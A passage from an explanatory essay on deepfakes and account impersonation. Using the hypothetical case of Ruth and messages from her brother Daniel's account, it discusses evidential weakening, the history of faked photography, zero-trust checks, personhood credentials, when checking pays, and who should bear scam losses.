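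The video result is reassuring, but it dates from 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much harder to make. Awareness of deepfakes was already growing then. In the first experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of them, compared with 8% in the repeat less than two years later. Most of what Ruth gets from Daniel is text, the form in which denials worked best. But she knows her brother's habits and has no partisan reason to side with him, so she may be harder to convince than a voter.

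### How much weaker does a message become?

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that a video is weaker evidence of an event once people can fake such videos. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains this with Fallis's example of snakes. Predators can tell from a coral snake's colours that it is venomous, but the colours are weaker evidence of venom where harmless king snakes look similar.

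The strength of a sign depends on how much more likely it is when the thing it indicates is true than when it is false. For a message against the sale of the water company, sent from Daniel's account, this is

strength = chance of the message if Daniel opposes the sale ÷ chance of it if he doesn't

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance Daniel would send such a message if he opposed the sale, and a 0.1% chance he would send it if he didn't, perhaps as a joke. The message is then 100 times as likely if he opposes the sale. If impostors also send the same message from 1% of accounts, whatever the owners think, it is only about (10 + 1) ÷ (0.1 + 1) = 10 times as likely.

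A small number of fakes has removed most of the message's strength as evidence, but Ruth can still learn a lot from it. Suppose she had thought Daniel equally likely to be for or against the sale. Without fakes, the message would have made her 99% sure he was against it, and with them it makes her 91% sure. If impostors used only one account in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would be 91 and she could be almost 99% sure.

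How much Ruth should doubt Daniel's messages therefore depends on how common fakes are. *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves*, a reply to Fallis, makes a similar point about photographs and videos. It argues that fakes may well cause more false beliefs, but that the threat could still be negligible. Harris is more worried, and argues that fakes can threaten knowledge in a place where they probably exist, even if nobody there has encountered one. Ruth might then be right that Daniel wrote to her but not know that he did.

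People might also doubt calls and messages from those they know more than the numbers justify. No published survey seems to have tracked whether this trust has fallen. Players in Müller and Choong's listening game rejected genuine speech more often in 2026 than in 2021, but the voices weren't their friends'. OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* reports that voice scams have "eroded trust in mobile networks", but this entry, another machine-written summary, gives no measurement of trust. Ruth could also distrust her phone company and still believe a call from Daniel.

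### How people lived with earlier fakes

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks the case that deepfakes erode trust misdescribes what people trusted. Rini holds that watching a video has been rather like seeing the event oneself, with no need to trust whoever filmed it. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always depended on many people, including those who design cameras, edit footage and publish it, and on the rules these people follow. Readers can trust news photographs largely because newspapers punish photographers who alter them. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules, as do misleading cuts and videos shown out of context. Such deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse, but it still gives viewers the same kind of knowledge.

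The history of photography supports this. In the 1860s William Mumler sold "spirit photographs" made by exposing the same plate more than once. After his trial in 1869, the New York World asked who could still trust the accuracy of a photograph. Two years later the portrait photographer Eugène Appert posed actors in scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He replaced the actors' heads with those of real Commune members and sold the images as genuine. By the 1880s, newspapers routinely altered the photographs they printed.

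New technology did not end this. By the late 1890s American journalists saw themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, had become an insult. News photographers later adopted the same standard. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* argues that dependence on shared rules also helps explain why the deepfake catastrophe that seemed imminent in 2018 hasn't happened.

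But the adjustment took decades, and it did not serve everyone equally. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up colour film to reproduce white skin accurately, so dark-skinned people's faces were often lost in shadow in photographs. Habgood-Coote counts this as a failure of the same social practice, so a system of trust can seem to work well for most people while it keeps failing others.

The comparison with newspapers also has an important gap, because the intruder in Daniel's account doesn't belong to a profession that could expel him. An editor can sack a photographer who fakes pictures, and that threat restrains photographers who want to stay in the profession.

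A defender of adaptation can answer that it can work even if the intruder follows no rules, as long as everyone else changes what they do. Many people now know about the forged email senders that surprised the Indiana students in 2005, and mail providers check for them. Habgood-Coote also suggests that people can check different sources of testimony against one another. Ruth's mother or Daniel's wife may mention what Daniel thinks of the sale, even if Ruth suspects nothing.

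This answer works better for fraud than for persuasion. People learn from deceptions they discover, but someone persuaded by a false message may never discover the deception.

### Trusting the channel instead of the voice

Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, proposes a more deliberate change, which is to extend the computer security principle of "zero trust" to voices and faces. Under this principle, a company's network accepts no user or device merely because it is already inside. Employees would likewise treat any voice, image or video as possibly fake until a separate check confirms it. Someone who received an unusual payment request on a video call might phone a number already on file, or send a prompt to the caller's phone for approval.

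Xavier supports the case partly with security companies' figures for the growth of deepfakes, which are weak evidence of how many attacks there are. But the case for the procedure doesn't depend on them. At Arup, a call to the finance chief on a known number could have stopped the fraud before the first transfer.

The stronger objection is that, outside an office, Ruth would spend much of her time checking if she demanded proof before believing anything Daniel sent, and he might reasonably take offence. Harris warns that people who find it too much work to tell real from fake may give up trying to find things out.

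Xavier could reply that the doubt is about the account, not Daniel, and that the extra checks are for sensitive requests. Few brothers would mind a call before a large loan. But hardly anyone would consider a message about water pipes sensitive, so the rule wouldn't require a check.

### Proving that a person is there

Software could do some of the checking without troubling Ruth. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that shows a website that its user is a human being without revealing which one. It might work like this:

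1. An institution such as a tax authority confirms that someone is a real person and has no credential from it already. It then issues one, which she stores on her phone.
2. When she joins a website, her phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential. The proof doesn't reveal which credential it is.
3. The website knows her by a pseudonym that works only there. It can refuse her a second account, but neither it nor the issuer can trace what she does elsewhere, even if they pool their records.

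The scheme relies on the fact that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. It would make running thousands of invented profiles much harder.

The credential would do less against someone posing as Daniel. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm anyone's legal identity, so a website can't use it to check that a person is who he claims to be. The website could still suspend an impostor once it caught him and refuse him a new account. The credential would help even less against account takeover, because Daniel's account would keep its proof of personhood while an intruder wrote from it, unless the website asked for fresh proof.

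The scheme also has social drawbacks. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a system based on such documents would shut them out at first. Readers might dismiss anyone who chose not to get a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Websites could also use the scheme as a pretext to collect pictures of people's identity documents.

A single issuer would have great power over who can take part in online life, so Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. This reduces central control but weakens the limit on accounts per person. With five issuers, someone could hold five credentials and open five accounts on a website that accepts them all.

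Two people who know each other can avoid most of these drawbacks. Ruth and Daniel can agree on a code word or compare safety numbers in person, without an issuer or documents. The relationship that makes Daniel worth impersonating also gives them a private way to check. This doesn't help Ruth with a politician she follows but has never met, because she would need an institution to vouch for the politician's identity.

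### When is it worth checking?

A simple model helps to explain why people might check some messages and not others. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Checking pays when

chance that the message is fake × loss if it is > cost of checking

Suppose a message from Daniel's account asks Ruth for $5,000, and 1% of such messages are fake. If she sends the money without checking, her expected loss is 0.01 × $5,000 = $50. A two-minute call to Daniel takes about $1 worth of her time, so she should make it. The call would be worth making even if only one such message in 1,000 were fake.

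Now take the message about the water company, with the same 1% chance that it is fake. Suppose the wrong decision would cost each of the town's 20,000 residents $500, and Ruth's vote has one chance in 5,000 of settling it. Suppose also that a fake message would turn her vote the wrong way. Her own expected loss is

0.01 × 1/5,000 × $500 = $0.001

For the town as a whole, it is 20,000 times as much, or $20.

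| | Request for $5,000 | Message about the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's expected loss if she doesn't check | $50 | $0.001 |
| Everyone's expected loss, including hers | $50 | $20 |
| Cost of a call to Daniel | $1 | $1 |

The call about the vote would be well worth making for the town as a whole, but Ruth's own share of the benefit is only a tenth of a cent. Economists call this an externality, because most of the harm from her not checking falls on other people. If thousands of readers also don't check, a false campaign could decide the vote even though none of them was careless by their own standards.

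The $20 estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a fake message always changes a vote for the worse. If only one in 20 did, the town's expected loss would be $1, no more than the cost of the call. If the message's argument were sound, a changed vote might do the town no harm.

The model also assumes Ruth cares only about her own money. She may want to vote well for her neighbours' sake, or hate the thought of a stranger using her brother's name. She may also enjoy calling Daniel, in which case checking is no burden. The model therefore probably underestimates how often people in close families would check.

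When the request is for money, it probably overestimates how often people check. It shows when a check is worth making, but Ruth doesn't know the true chance that a message is fake, and a familiar name makes that chance seem smaller. Fraudsters also make checking seem dangerous. The caller in Martinez made Deborah Del Mastro believe that hanging up could endanger her daughter, which is a much stronger deterrent than a $1 cost.

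The two messages still differ after all these corrections. Readers have their own reason to check a request for money, but almost none to check an argument. The habits people form to avoid fraud may therefore do little to protect their opinions. Someone who has learned to watch for requests for money may even become less careful when a message doesn't contain one.

### Who should carry the burden?

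The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When an account is stolen, that is often the company that runs it, because one good warning to Daniel can protect all 150 of his contacts. When a phone number is faked, it is the telephone companies, because they can check a call's signature and Ruth can't. Banks can delay an unusual payment while they ask about it. Ruth is best placed only when the check depends on something she alone knows, such as whether Daniel sounds like himself.

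Some countries have begun to share out the losses from these scams. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. Critics worried that customers would grow careless if they expected reimbursement. The rules partly address this by letting firms refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable.

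Singapore's framework, in force since December 2024, also covers telephone companies. If a bank neglected a listed duty, such as sending transaction alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed in its duties over text messages, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss under these rules. The framework covers fake websites that pose as businesses or public bodies to collect login details, but not a loan that Ruth willingly sends to someone posing as Daniel.

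Both sets of rules apply only when someone has made a payment, and a vote influenced by an impostor can't be refunded. Lawmakers could make messaging companies liable for political messages sent from stolen accounts, but that would give the companies a strong reason to monitor private political conversations. On an encrypted service, they would have to weaken the encryption or scan messages on people's phones, which could easily do more harm than the impostors do.

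A duty to report takeovers would be less intrusive, because it wouldn't depend on what anyone had written. When Daniel finds an intruder's device on his account and removes it, the app could notify everyone the device had messaged. On WhatsApp, Ruth's phone could mark the false messages itself, without the company reading them. Ruth wouldn't have to do anything, and she could then judge the argument about the water company knowing it hadn't come from her brother. But if Daniel found the device only after polling day, she would already have voted.
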